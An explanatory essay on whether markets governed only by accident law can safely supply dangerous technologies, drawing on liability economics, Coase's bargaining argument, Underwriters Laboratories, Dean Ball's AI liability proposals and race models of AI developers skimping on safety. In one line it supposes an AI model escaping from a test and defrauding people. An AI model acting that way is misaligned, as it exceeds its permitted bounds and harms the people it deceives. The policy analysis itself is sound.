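# Whether Unregulated Markets Can Stably Provide Dangerous Technologies

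## What the question asks

Some technologies are useful to the people who buy them and dangerous to others who never agreed to the risk. Steam boilers, chemical plants and nuclear reactors are familiar cases, and advanced artificial intelligence may be another. Economists and lawyers have argued for about a century over how a society should handle them. At one extreme, firms sell what they like and pay in court for the damage they do. At the other, a public authority licenses the product, inspects it, or runs the whole supply itself. The question is whether the first arrangement, a market with no safety rules of its own, can supply a dangerous technology safely for decades.

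### Harm to people outside the sale

Economists call damage of this kind an externality, or external harm. It falls on people who neither buy nor sell the product, and the product's price does not reflect it. Helbling (2010), in *What Are Externalities?*, uses the traditional example of pollution. A factory owner counts the direct costs of production but not the harm the smoke does to people living nearby, so the factory produces more than it would if the owner also had to pay for this harm.

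In a more everyday case, a heavier car protects the people inside it in a crash but endangers those in the other vehicle. The buyer pays for the extra steel and fuel in return for that protection, but the other driver has no say in the purchase. Anderson and Auffhammer (2011), in *Pounds that Kill*, measured the danger using police records of crashes in eight American states. The National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of their work, *Vehicle Weight and Automotive Fatalities*, reports that the data covered 4.8 million collisions, each with a 0.19% chance of a death. Being hit by a vehicle 1,000 pounds heavier raised that chance by 47%, or roughly one more death per thousand collisions. The later published version, *Pounds That Kill*, gives a range of 40 to 50% and values the total accident-related harm at $136 billion a year.

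Anderson and Auffhammer describe the car market as an arms race. Each buyer is safer in a heavier car, whatever the others drive. But once everyone has one, road deaths may have changed little, even though everyone has paid for a heavier car.

In principle, the people at risk could pay the others to drive lighter vehicles. In the 1960 article that started this line of thought, Ronald Coase pointed out that private bargains can remove an external harm without a tax or regulation. Helbling explains that this works only where property rights are clear, bargaining takes little time or money, and neither side knows more than the other. Drivers can't make such bargains because they have no way of knowing whom they will collide with.

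Harm to customers works differently, because a customer can refuse to buy. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005), a survey of the economics of accident law, uses the idea of a "full price", which is the price on the label plus the accident losses the customer expects to bear. A water heater that may burst and flood the house has a full price well above its label price. Buyers who know this choose the make with the lowest full price, so a manufacturer who can fix the fault cheaply does so even if no court requires it.

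Market pressure for safety depends on what buyers know. If they know how dangerous water heaters are on average but cannot tell which makes are safer, no manufacturer can charge more for a safer one, and in Shavell's model (with no liability) none of them spends anything on safety. If buyers also underestimate the average danger, they buy too many heaters. A worried customer can still decline to buy, but a person whose parked car is hit by a firm's lorry has no such choice, and what he knows about the firm's brakes will not change the price of its goods.

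Many technologies harm both their users and bystanders, in different proportions. Medicines mostly injure patients, and air crashes mostly kill passengers. A good safety record in either industry is therefore weaker evidence about technologies that mostly harm bystanders.

### Liability, insurance and rules set in advance

Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm after it has happened. Under strict liability, an injurer pays for all the harm he causes. Under negligence, the more common rule, he pays only for harm that due care would have prevented, and the courts decide how much care was due. American law keeps strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives.

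In Shavell's basic model, *x* is spending on care, *p*(*x*) is the probability of an accident, which falls as *x* rises, and *h* is the harm if the accident happens. The best level of care for society minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*, the cost of precautions plus the expected harm. A firm that owes its victims nothing minimises *x* alone, so it spends nothing on care.

To extend one of Shavell's examples, suppose a plant could do $1 million of damage to its neighbours. The yearly chance is 1% if the owner does nothing and 0.2% if he spends $3,000 on precautions. Doing nothing costs $10,000 a year in expected harm. Taking precautions lowers the total to $5,000, which is the $3,000 spent plus $2,000 of remaining expected harm.

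Under strict liability the owner faces these sums himself, so he takes the precautions and the full $5,000 goes into the price of his product. Under negligence he also takes the precautions, because they cost $3,000 and he would otherwise expect to pay $10,000 in damages. But he then owes nothing for the accidents that still happen, so the neighbours bear the remaining $2,000. The product is a little too cheap, and people buy a little too much of it. Negligence law can thus make firms careful and still allow too much of the dangerous activity, and the excess grows with the harm that remains after due care.

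All of this assumes that the owner can pay. Lawyers call someone judgment-proof if he could not pay in full for the harm he may be liable for. If the owner of the plant has only $100,000 to lose, doing nothing costs him 1% of that, or $1,000 a year, so spending $3,000 on precautions looks like a waste of money under either rule. Most drivers are in this position. Anderson and Auffhammer point out that the US Department of Transportation valued a life at $5.8 million, while only 7% of American families had more than $1 million in wealth in 2001. Compulsory insurance did not make up the difference, since 44 states required $25,000 or less of injury cover per person.

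Insurance lets many people share a loss that would ruin any one of them, and it changes how careful they are. If an insurer can see a firm's precautions, it will charge careless firms more, so they still have a reason to take care. Otherwise it faces moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. The usual remedy is partial cover, which leaves the insured firm to bear some of the loss from an accident.

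Liability applies after harm has occurred, and it deters firms because they fear having to pay. Rules set in advance are public safety requirements, such as licences, inspections and mandatory tests, that apply before any harm. Bryan and Teodoridis (2024), in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*, describe a middle course, in which a regulator lets a product onto the market and withdraws it if it proves harmful. Self-regulation means that firms set and enforce their own safety standards, singly or together. It sometimes has a public backstop, which is a state authority that can step in when self-regulation or insurance fails.

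### Markets are never quite on their own

Market-only provision means supply under general property, contract and accident law, with no safety rule specific to the technology. The state still enforces those general laws. *Efficient Regulation* (Shleifer 2010) illustrates this with workplace safety. A worker can bargain for safer conditions, a firm can insure against accidents, and an industry association can publish standards for parties to include in their contracts. All of these arrangements end up in court when someone is hurt and nobody wants to pay.

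The state is also involved from the beginning. Patents let a firm keep the returns on its inventions, and governments usually have to subsidise basic research because, as Helbling notes, property rights in it are hard to define. The state's role can be large, as it was in American nuclear power. General Electric and Westinghouse were private companies, but Bryan and Teodoridis point out that the government subsidised both research and the industry's liability insurance. It would be misleading to call the result either a private market or a state project.

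Market-only provision is a matter of degree, so it is useful to ask of any case which parts the state supplied. The United States before 1900 came fairly close to provision by markets alone. According to *The Rise of the Regulatory State* (Glaeser and Shleifer, 2001), courts rather than agencies dealt with industrial accidents and the safety of food and medicines, and judges regularly struck down early attempts at regulation in the name of freedom of contract. Even then, the state, through its courts, decided how much of the harm firms had to pay for. In 1866 New York's highest court held that a railroad which started a fire was liable only for the house next to it, not for the others that burned.

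### Three senses of "stable"

People who disagree about whether markets can "stably" supply a dangerous technology often mean different things by the word. A market has competitive stability if no firm gains by taking less care than the others. Shleifer gives reasons to doubt that markets have this stability by default. A firm that is short of capital and under price pressure can save money today by skimping on precautions, and the temptation grows when its rivals skimp. If an accident happens, the firm may win in court, settle cheaply with a desperate victim, or go bankrupt.

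A technology has safety stability if neither harm per use nor total harm keeps growing as the technology spreads. Total harm can grow even while harm per use falls. For example, if the accident rate per journey halves while the number of journeys quadruples, deaths double. The arrangement for providing the technology has institutional stability if it survives the accidents that happen under it instead of being replaced after one.

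An arrangement can have one of these properties and lack the others. For example, if every firm in a trade takes no care, no firm can gain by taking less. The market is then competitively stable, even though injuries accumulate as sales continue.

The same split can appear over time. *A Theory of Endogenous Institutional Change* (Greif and Laitin, 2004) uses the game theorist's idea of a self-enforcing institution, in which each participant is already doing the best he can given what the others do, so nobody has a reason to leave. The paper argues that such an institution can end even without an outside shock, because the behaviour it produces can slowly alter the conditions it depends on. Nothing visible happens for a long time, until the conditions pass a critical level and people stop behaving in the old way.

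The American courts of the late nineteenth century seem to fit. Large corporations did well under them and had little reason to want a different system. On estimates that Glaeser and Shleifer cite, the families of workers killed in industrial accidents received about eight months' pay on average, and nothing in some 40% of cases. Yet between 1887 and 1917 regulatory agencies took over much of the courts' work. Glaeser and Shleifer attribute this to industrial growth, which had made corporations rich enough to outspend, pressure or bribe the people who judged them. The change itself is not in dispute, but the weight they give to corruption is open to argument, because part of their evidence comes from campaigning journalists of the day, who were not neutral.

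### Why the historical record misleads

Past technologies are the best evidence on these questions, but the sample is skewed because disasters that kill many people at once tend to lead to regulation. Shleifer reports a view among economists that regulation is often just what the public demands in a crisis, whether or not something better is available. He doubts that politics alone can explain why rich democracies regulate so much. Even if he is right, the selection problem remains, because disasters still often lead to regulation.

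If spectacular accidents prompt regulation, technologies that have them, such as steamboats, drop out of the market-only group early. Those that remain in it for long are mostly those whose harms were small, or else slow and hidden, as with lead in petrol. Shavell mentions people who breathe in a colourless, odourless carcinogen and do not sue because they do not know that anything is happening to them. A long market-only record with few scandals may therefore mean that the technology was mild, or that nobody could notice the damage.

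Comparing regulated industries with unregulated ones has the same fault. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, argues that societies have on the whole been sensible to leave ordinary accident risks to the courts and to regulate activities with serious hazards to health or the environment. If he is right, regulated industries tend to be more dangerous to begin with, so comparing their accident rates with those of unregulated industries is a poor way to judge regulation.

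Comparing a single technology before and after a law avoids that problem, but any improvement may have other causes. Suppose deaths per journey have been falling by 5% a year because engineers keep improving the machine. If a law passes and that trend continues, the death rate will be about 40% lower ten years later even if the law contributed nothing. Reform also tends to follow an unusually bad year, and the next year is usually better anyway. Both effects can make a law look more effective than it was. But firms that expect a law may improve before it passes, which can make it look as if it had no effect.

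Research on car weight shows how much this matters even with good modern data. Most earlier studies compared average vehicle weight with national death rates over time, and they reached differing conclusions. Anderson and Auffhammer say the ideal experiment would assign heavy and light cars at random, which nobody can do. They instead studied what happened once two cars had collided, and checked whether drivers of heavy cars were prone to worse crashes. They seem not to be, since weight does not predict deaths when two cars of equal weight collide. Historical cases seldom allow such a clean comparison. The nearest substitutes are the trend before the law and the record of places or firms that the law did not cover.

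### Three positions

The first position is that accident law is enough, because if courts make firms pay for the harm they do, contracts, insurance and self-interest will provide any other safeguards needed. The second is that when only a few firms matter, as with frontier AI developers (companies that train AI models at or near the highest current capability), they can bind one another to common standards. The third is that the state must set rules in advance, because payment afterwards may be too small, too late or impossible.

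Few people need to favor liability alone or regulation alone. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, finds that neither is necessarily better and that using both is generally an advantage. Regulators lack perfect information, and injurers sometimes escape a lawsuit or cannot pay, so each method can cover some of the other's failures. The remaining disagreement is about how much to rely on each for a given technology.

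The answer depends largely on facts. Shavell's 1983 paper names four that decide between courts and regulators: whether firms or the authority know more about the danger, whether the injurer could pay for the worst harm he might do, how likely he is to be sued, and what each system costs to run. Shleifer would add the quality of the courts, since he thinks the case for regulation arises when litigation is expensive, unpredictable or biased, though he grants that regulators often have deeper problems than judges. The second position depends instead on whether firms can see how much care their rivals are taking and can penalize a rival that takes less.

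## The case for markets governed by accident law

People who think accident law is enough argue that a firm that has to pay for the harm it does will look for the cheapest way to prevent it, whatever its motives. They add that the firm usually knows more about its own machinery than any official could. Their argument draws on an article about straying cattle, a simple calculation from the economics of liability, and a long-standing distrust of regulators.

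### Bargaining over harm

*The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960) begins with a factory whose smoke harms its neighbours. Most economists of the time followed Arthur Pigou and wanted to make the owner pay damages, tax him, or keep the factory out of residential districts. Coase thought these remedies often gave bad results because economists reached them by asking how to restrain the factory. Stopping the smoke spares the neighbours but harms the owner, so the choice is which of the two harms to allow.

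His main example is a rancher whose cattle stray onto a neighbour's land. Two steers destroy three tons of crops a year, and three destroy six. A ton sells for $1. If the rancher has to pay for the damage, the third steer costs him $3 a year, and he keeps it only if it earns him more than that. Now suppose he isn't liable. The farmer will pay him up to $3 a year to get rid of the third steer, so he gives up $3 by keeping it. The steer costs him the same either way and the herd ends up the same size, but the farmer is poorer if the rancher isn't liable.

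Sometimes the victim can avoid the harm more cheaply than the injurer. Coase imagines a piece of land where the crop sells for $12 and costs $10 to grow. If the rancher's cattle trample $3 worth of it each year, he owes the farmer $3 in damages, though the crop earns the farmer only $2. Both men would be better off if the rancher paid the farmer between $2 and $3 a year not to plant there. A ban on straying cattle would prevent this bargain.

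Coase knew that such bargains are often too expensive to make, and he called the assumption that they cost nothing "very unrealistic". Later economists nevertheless turned the cattle example into the "Coase theorem". According to *The Coase Theorem at Sixty* (Medema 2020), Coase never meant to offer a theorem. He used the fiction of costless bargaining to show the error of Pigou's approach, which he thought equally fictional.

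Coase wanted economists to compare markets, large firms, regulation, and doing nothing as they work in practice, since all of them have costs. He believed that his colleagues overestimated the benefits of regulation, but admitted that this belief did not settle where regulation should stop. He also thought regulation was most likely to do better than the alternatives when a harm, such as smoke, affects many people. A chemical plant or a reactor can endanger thousands of strangers at once, so by Coase's reasoning bargaining offers them little protection. The case for markets in such technologies must therefore depend mainly on the courts.

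### How liability makes a firm careful

Accident law does not require injurers and victims to meet before an accident. Suppose a chemical firm has a 2% chance each year of an accident that would do $200 million of damage to the people around it. A safety system that costs $1 million a year would cut the chance to 1%. Under strict liability, the firm expects to pay $4 million a year in damages without the system (2% of $200 million) and $2 million with it. Spending $1 million saves it $2 million, so it buys the system even if no inspector orders it to or knows that such a system exists.

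The firm also has a reason to stop adding safety systems at the right point. Suppose a second system would cost another $1.5 million a year and cut the chance of an accident from 1% to 0.5%.

| Precautions | Yearly cost of care | Yearly chance of accident | Expected damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 million | $4 million |
| One system | $1 million | 1% | $2 million | $3 million |
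| Two systems | $2.5 million | 0.5% | $1 million | $3.5 million |

The second system costs $1.5 million and prevents $1 million of expected harm, so the firm leaves it out, and on these figures society should want it to. Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, gives a similar example, in which the total cost to society is 15 with no care, 13 with moderate care and 14 with high care. A regulator who insisted on the safest possible plant would choose high care, even though moderate care costs society less.

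Strict liability is also easier for courts to apply than negligence. Shavell points out in his survey of accident law that under strict liability a court needs to observe only the harm. Under negligence it must also work out how much care was right and how much the firm took, which is hard, and some precautions leave no trace. Shavell's example is how often a driver checks his mirror. Many precautions in a plant are similar, such as how closely the night shift watches the gauges. Strict liability gives the firm a reason to take these precautions too, because it pays for the harm if they fail. A safety code written in advance has the same weakness as negligence, since an inspector can enforce only what he can check.

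Supporters of liability for AI disagree about whether to use strict liability or negligence. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* compares building frontier AI to keeping wild animals or blasting with dynamite, activities for which the law already imposes strict liability, making people pay for the harm they cause however careful they were. Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, prefers negligence for the large general-purpose models on which other AI products run, partly because it takes more account of the benefits a risky activity brings to outsiders. A firm under strict liability pays for all the harm it does but cannot charge for all the good, so it may do too little of a useful activity.

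### Customers, business partners and private inspectors

Firms also face pressure from the people they trade with. Dean Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, expects AI developers to depend heavily on their reputations when they sell the automation of office work to large companies, especially those in regulated industries. He thinks a respected safety certificate could matter more to a developer than the threat of an ordinary government fine. Pressure from customers protects strangers only if the customers care about them or expect to pay for harm to them.

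Companies that use someone else's software often expect to pay if it injures an outsider, because the outsider may sue them, so they ask the supplier for an indemnity, a promise to cover their losses. In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Ball writes that cloud computing companies routinely indemnify customers for low-risk uses. He also quotes Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, as saying that nobody can deploy today's AI systems unless some human indemnifies them. Indemnities can therefore pass the cost of an injury back to the company best placed to prevent it, even though the victim never dealt with that company, but only if the victim can sue somebody.

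Underwriters Laboratories (UL), the best-known private safety inspector, grew out of the insurance trade. In 1893 fire insurers hired William Henry Merrill, an electrical engineer, to examine the wiring at the world's fair in Chicago, where many of the electrical installations were untried. According to UL Research Institutes' *Our History*, the fair ran without a major electrical fire. Merrill then opened the small laboratory in the city that became UL, with $350 of equipment, and signed his first test report on 24 March 1894. Underwriters Laboratories' *129 Years* dates UL's first safety standard, for tin-clad fire doors, to 1903. UL has since written more than 1,700 standards, covering products from life jackets to lithium-ion batteries.

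Supporters of markets can fairly cite Underwriters Laboratories (UL) as evidence that firms will submit to outside testing for commercial reasons. No statute was needed to create UL's testing. Fire insurers paid when a building burned, so they wanted to know which devices started fires, much as boiler insurers wanted to know which boilers would burst. Manufacturers could then show both insurers and buyers that their products had passed the test.

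The number of fires UL prevented is harder to establish, because these histories are the organisation's own and do not measure it. Fire is also a favourable case because it usually destroys the policyholder's own building first, so the insurer who bears the loss already has a contract with the person who chose the wiring. Preventing these fires protects the neighbours too, without anyone having to act on their behalf. Where a technology harms only strangers, an insurer has no financial reason to prevent the harm unless a court can make its client pay. UL is also no longer a purely private arrangement, since the American workplace safety agency now approves it and other laboratories to test products.

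### The objection to regulators

Supporters of markets can grant that courts and insurers make mistakes and still argue that a regulator would make worse ones. Coase described regulation as the work of "a fallible administration subject to political pressures and operating without any competitive check". He added that general rules have to cover many different cases, and that officials will enforce them in some cases where they clearly do not fit.

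The deeper version of this objection, which economists associate with Friedrich Hayek, concerns knowledge. He held that the knowledge an economy depends on, much of it about local circumstances, is scattered among many people, and that no central office can collect it. For example, an engineer who works with a valve every day knows things about it that the ministry does not, such as that it sticks in cold weather. Liability gives her employer a reason to use what she knows without anyone having to report it to the ministry.

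Ball follows Hayek in preferring law that sets out a process for solving problems to law that aims at a fixed goal. He thinks AI shows why fixed rules fail. Several laws and proposals identified the most dangerous models by characteristics such as the amount of computation used to train them. Developers then learned to improve models greatly by adding a stage of training that taught them to reason through problems. Many of the thresholds would have missed the resulting models, even though they were plainly among the most capable of their day.

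A regulator who knows less than the firms he oversees tends to defer to them. Economists call the result regulatory capture, and Ball stresses that it can happen without corruption, because officials and engineers who meet every week come to see things the same way. Established firms may then obtain rules that suit them and that newcomers cannot afford to follow. Ball finds that technology companies have seldom lobbied for such protection in recent decades. He worries more about professions that AI threatens, such as law, medicine and teaching. A single powerful AI regulator would give them one place to lobby for restrictions, such as a rule that a licensed professional must check all AI output.

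Even a well-designed agency may lack the resources to do its job. Ball gives the example of the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces American export controls on AI chips. Both parties in Congress supported the controls, yet the bureau was underfunded and worked with outdated computers.

Regulators also tend to react to the most recent scandal. The public blames officials for disasters they allowed but rarely for useful products they delayed, so officials have good reason to guard against a repeat of the accident everyone remembers. Courts also act after accidents, but the threat of liability covers accidents nobody has thought of yet, since a chemical firm has to pay for an explosion whatever caused it.

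These arguments are about incentives, and they don't establish how often real agencies behave this way. They also leave out the weaknesses of courts. Judges and juries know even less about chemical plants than a specialist agency does, and rich companies can put pressure on courts as well as on regulators. Strict liability reduces the need for expertise because the court does not have to judge the firm's precautions, but the court still needs some expertise to decide what caused the harm and how much it was worth.

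### Ball's quarrel with accident law

Ball is an unusual ally for supporters of liability because he distrusts courts nearly as much as he distrusts regulators. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)* gives his version of the history. Contracts had long mostly settled who would pay when something went wrong with a product. In the mid-twentieth century, a group of American judges and scholars extended strict liability to manufacturers, and courts began to override contracts that assigned liability differently. The reformers expected firms to invest in safety and insure the remaining risk.

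Ball calls the outcome a failure. Premiums for medical malpractice insurance rose by 30% a year between the late 1970s and the early 1980s. Many vaccine makers closed or left the American market, and towns across the country found insurance too expensive or, for some, impossible to get. He says victims receive only about half of what defendants pay in accident cases, compared with 85% under the federal scheme that compensates people injured by vaccines. These are serious problems, but Ball also says that nobody can tell how many lives strict liability saved, so his verdict leaves out the benefits.

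Ball's position on AI is narrower than this history might suggest. If a developer's model escaped from a test and began defrauding people, he would let the victims sue the developer. He objects to making developers pay for harm their customers cause. A power company may have to pay when a badly maintained line starts a fire, but people don't sue it when a criminal uses its electricity. Liability usually depends on whether the defendant could reasonably have foreseen the harm. Ball thinks this test doesn't work for a product that can assist with almost any activity, because almost any misuse of it is foreseeable.

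For misuse, Ball proposes state-backed private certification. A government commission would license several competing private bodies, and each would set safety standards and carry out yearly audits of the developers that chose to join it. A certified developer would be protected from lawsuits over its customers' misuse unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Because developers might all choose the most lenient certifier, Ball would have every developer lose its protection if the commission revoked its certifier's licence. The scheme resembles UL in its use of private testers, but it depends on a statute and a public licensing body, so it is not market-only provision.

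### Can a contract protect a bystander?

Ball would like to bring back contracts for ordinary commercial risks. In his second essay, AI systems acting for the developer and the customer would negotiate terms to fit each use. A developer might promise a florist generous cover and a hospital much less. The contract could also estimate the likely harm to outsiders and set aside compensation for them. In return, developers who took part would be shielded from accident claims.

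Several readers objected in the comments on Hyperdimensional that a bystander has signed no contract, and that what she would accept in a negotiation depends on what she could win in court without a deal. They also argued that the developer can make its product safer far more easily than she can protect herself from it. Ball replied that contracts can help with some harms to third parties. He conceded that they may not be able to address others, though he suspected these were relatively rare.

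The critics have the stronger case. Two companies have little reason to write a payment to bystanders into their contract unless the law would otherwise make them pay, and a shield against lawsuits would remove that reason. Ball answers that legislators could set minimum terms, as they already do for insurance contracts. That might work, but then the bystanders' protection would come from the legislature.

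### What the argument needs

The chemical firm's safety system costs $1 million a year and removes a 1% chance of an accident, so it is worth buying only if the firm expects an accident to cost it at least $100 million, half of the harm the accident would do. If victims would win less than half of their cases, or if the firm has less than $100 million to lose (the judgment-proof problem), the firm can expect to save money by leaving the system out.

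For accident law to work, someone must be able to identify the injurer, prove that it caused the harm, and collect damages. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil, who favours using accident law against AI risks, says in AXRP's podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024) that liability works well when a driver hits a pedestrian but badly for pollution, because everyone harmed would have to sue. He suggests a tax for such cases.

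The courts must also be able to put a dollar value on the harm, though they don't have to get every case right. If juries awarded $100 million in half of all cases like the chemical firm's and $300 million in the rest, the firm would still expect to pay $200 million and would still buy the system. Consistent errors do more damage, since firms take too little care when awards are always too low, and useful products leave the market when they are always too high.

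Ball's main example of a bad price is the case of Dewayne Johnson, a Californian groundskeeper who developed cancer after a broken hose soaked him in the weedkiller Roundup. A jury awarded him $289 million, which appeals cut to $21 million. Ball thinks he should have lost, because regulators had judged the product unlikely to cause cancer. The science was less one-sided than this suggests, since the World Health Organization's cancer agency had classed the active ingredient as probably carcinogenic in 2015. Whether or not Roundup caused his cancer, the courts priced it inconsistently, with the first award almost fourteen times the final one.

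Finally, accident law works only if someone is left to sue, a working court can hear the case and a solvent defendant can pay. Even sympathisers doubt that the approach suits catastrophes. Ball says that his contracts would not be well suited to something like an accidental pandemic caused by a drug company's research with an AI system. He also doubts that lawsuits do much to prevent such disasters, because managers tend not to think about losses so extreme. For catastrophes he suggests federally supported collective insurance, like the nuclear industry's, or technical standards written narrowly for that purpose. An essay on AI and accident law in Lawfare, a legal publication, argues that liability has an important but subsidiary role, and that regulation would probably be the better choice if only one were available.

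## The case for agreement among a few firms

Accident law works poorly when a disaster would cost more than the firm responsible could pay. Some people who distrust regulators think the firms could solve this problem themselves. If only a few firms can make a dangerous product, they can agree on how carefully to make it and check that everyone complies. No official would need to master the technology, because the people who know it best would be watching each other.

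### Why small numbers help

Five firms can watch one another more easily than five hundred. They hire each other's former engineers, test each other's products and compete for the same customers, so they have a fair chance of noticing when one of them neglects safety. They also expect to keep dealing with each other, so a firm that cheats now has to consider how its rivals will respond.

Each firm in a small industry also has a large stake in the industry's reputation. After a serious accident, customers and politicians may turn against the technology because they can't tell careful makers from careless ones. American nuclear operators recognised this danger after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Suppose an accident at any firm would cost the industry $1 billion in lost sales, spread equally among its firms. A precaution that cuts one firm's yearly chance of an accident by one percentage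 point then saves the industry $10 million a year on average. Each firm's share of that saving is $2.5 million if there are four firms and $500,000 if there are twenty. If the precaution costs $2 million a year, a firm will buy it unprompted in the industry of four but not in the industry of twenty.

If the precaution costs $5 million, no firm in either industry buys it alone. But if all four firms in the smaller industry buy it, each spends $5 million and saves $10 million, because it also gains from the other three firms' precautions. An agreement to buy it would therefore leave each of the four firms $5 million better off.

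The argument is weaker if customers can tell the firms apart, since an accident at one firm may then send business to the others. It also covers only the harm that the industry itself bears. If an accident costs the firms $1 billion in sales but does $50 billion of damage to strangers, the firms will be far less careful than they should be, even under a perfectly enforced agreement.

### When cheating does not pay

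Economists use repeated games to find when such an agreement can last. Suppose *n* equal firms share a market worth 1 in each period, so each earns 1/*n* while all take the agreed care. A firm that secretly skimps on care can undercut the rest and take the whole market for one period. The others then notice and stop cooperating for good, and the cheat earns nothing afterwards.

Let δ be the weight a firm puts on the next period's profit compared with this period's. Cooperating forever is worth 1/*n* + δ/*n* + δ²/*n* + … = 1/(*n*(1 − δ)), and cheating is worth 1. Cooperation is therefore at least as good as cheating only if δ is at least 1 − 1/*n*. This minimum is 0.5 for two firms, 0.8 for five and 0.95 for twenty.

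The weight depends on the firm's patience and on the chance that there will be a next period. Suppose a firm values next period's money at 95% of today's and sees a 20% chance that the market will end before then. Its δ is 0.95 × 0.8, or 0.76. Four such firms could barely keep their agreement, and five could not. Slow detection also makes an agreement harder to keep. If the other firms need two periods to notice cheating, the minimum δ for five firms rises from 0.8 to about 0.89.

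These thresholds assume an unusually large reward for cheating. If one of five firms could only double its share for a period, from 20% to 40%, a weight of 0.5 would be enough. They also assume an unusually harsh punishment. In a dangerous industry, the obvious way to punish a rival that skimps on safety is to skimp as well, which puts more strangers at risk.

Firms can also use agreements to hold safety down. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, the European Commission fined several carmakers a total of about $1 billion after they worked together on technology to clean exhaust fumes and then agreed not to do better than the law required. The agreement kept competition between them stable, since none had to fear a cleaner rival, but it left people breathing the fumes worse off.

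Cooperation breaks down if the first firm to finish takes the market for good, because its rivals have no later round in which to punish it. The weight δ is then zero, and even two firms can't keep an agreement. Knowing in advance which round will be the last is nearly as bad. Every firm will cheat in that round regardless of what happened earlier, so the threat of retaliation can't deter cheating in the round before. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first.

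### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race of this kind. The paper is about AI, but the model fits any technology that gives its first maker a large advantage. Each of *n* teams has a random capability *c* between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the technology first. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster.

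A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The number μ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If μ is 2, the gap in skill between the best and worst possible teams is twice what a team can gain by dropping all its precautions.

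In the simplest case, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. All teams then choose the same safety level *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *se*, so the team gains ε*se*/μ. But with probability 1/*n* it would have won anyway, and in that case the cut makes a disaster more likely by ε, for an expected loss of ε/*n*. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = μ/(*en*). The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero if μ is at least *en*.

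If teams know their own capability but not their rivals', weak teams take the most risk, since they have no hope of winning otherwise. If everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, and its safety depends only on its lead over the second-strongest team. With a lead of Δ, it chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, capped at 1. If it took more care than that, the second team would gain by dropping enough precautions to overtake it.

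With μ = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

More enmity always raises the risk, and adding teams usually does too. But adding teams can lower the risk when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With the importance of skill set at μ = 5 and enmity at *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%, because only weak teams take chances and a weak team seldom beats four others.

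The results on knowledge are more mixed than the paper's abstract suggests. Complete ignorance is always the safest condition, but more knowledge does not always increase the risk. For example, with two teams, μ = 1 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is 56% if each team knows only its own capability but falls to 42% if both capabilities are public.

This is compatible with the idea that firms should watch one another, because the repeated game requires them to see their rivals' precautions, while the danger in the race comes from seeing their rivals' capabilities. In practice, though, it is hard to reveal one without the other. A test of whether an AI model can help design a pathogen shows how much care its developer needs to take, but rivals also learn from it how good the model is.

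Firms gain very little by racing. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), a paper on getting AI firms to commit to giving away part of any enormous profits, restates the model and gives a formula for each firm's expected payoff before it learns its capability. For five firms with *e* = 1, this payoff is a fifth of the chance that the project succeeds. With μ = 2 and public capabilities, it is about 0.07 if the firms race and 0.20 if they all take every precaution. The most capable firm wins in both cases. All five would do better under an enforceable agreement on full safety.

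Armstrong and his colleagues suggest reducing enmity by sharing discoveries, merging teams or agreeing on common aims. Their estimates of danger depend on the assumption that the first team to finish takes the whole prize. They call the bad outcome a disaster, but a team in the model loses only its own prize, so deaths among outsiders would add to the harm without changing any team's choice.

### Races with more than one round

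In later models, the race runs over many rounds, so a firm can respond to what its rival has just done. In *To regulate or not* (2019) and *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), firms choose in each round between safe work, which is slower and costs more, and unsafe work. The later paper adds a chance that customers discover the unsafe work and refuse to buy the product. Until that happens, firms divide the market's income in proportion to their speed.

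That rule gives an estimate of how often customers must catch unsafe work to cancel the gain from it. If unsafe work is three times as fast as safe work, a firm that skimps on safety against a careful rival gets three quarters of the income instead of half, so customers would have to catch it a third of the time. If unsafe work is only one and a half times as fast, catching it a sixth of the time is enough. These figures leave out the cost of safe work and the prize for finishing first, both of which make skimping more tempting.

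*To regulate or not* also includes a risk of setbacks that grows the more often a firm skips precautions. In the basic version, a setback harms only the firm that took the risk. This is a serious limitation here, because a firm that bears its own losses already has some reason to be careful. The paper's supplement covers wider harm to other firms and society.

Models like these assume how players behave, while *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) observed people playing such a game. Players responded to their opponent's choice in the previous round, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. Appetite for risk alone did not explain their choices. Companies with boards and shareholders may behave differently, but the result suggests that the firm that is behind is the most likely to break an agreement among leading firms.

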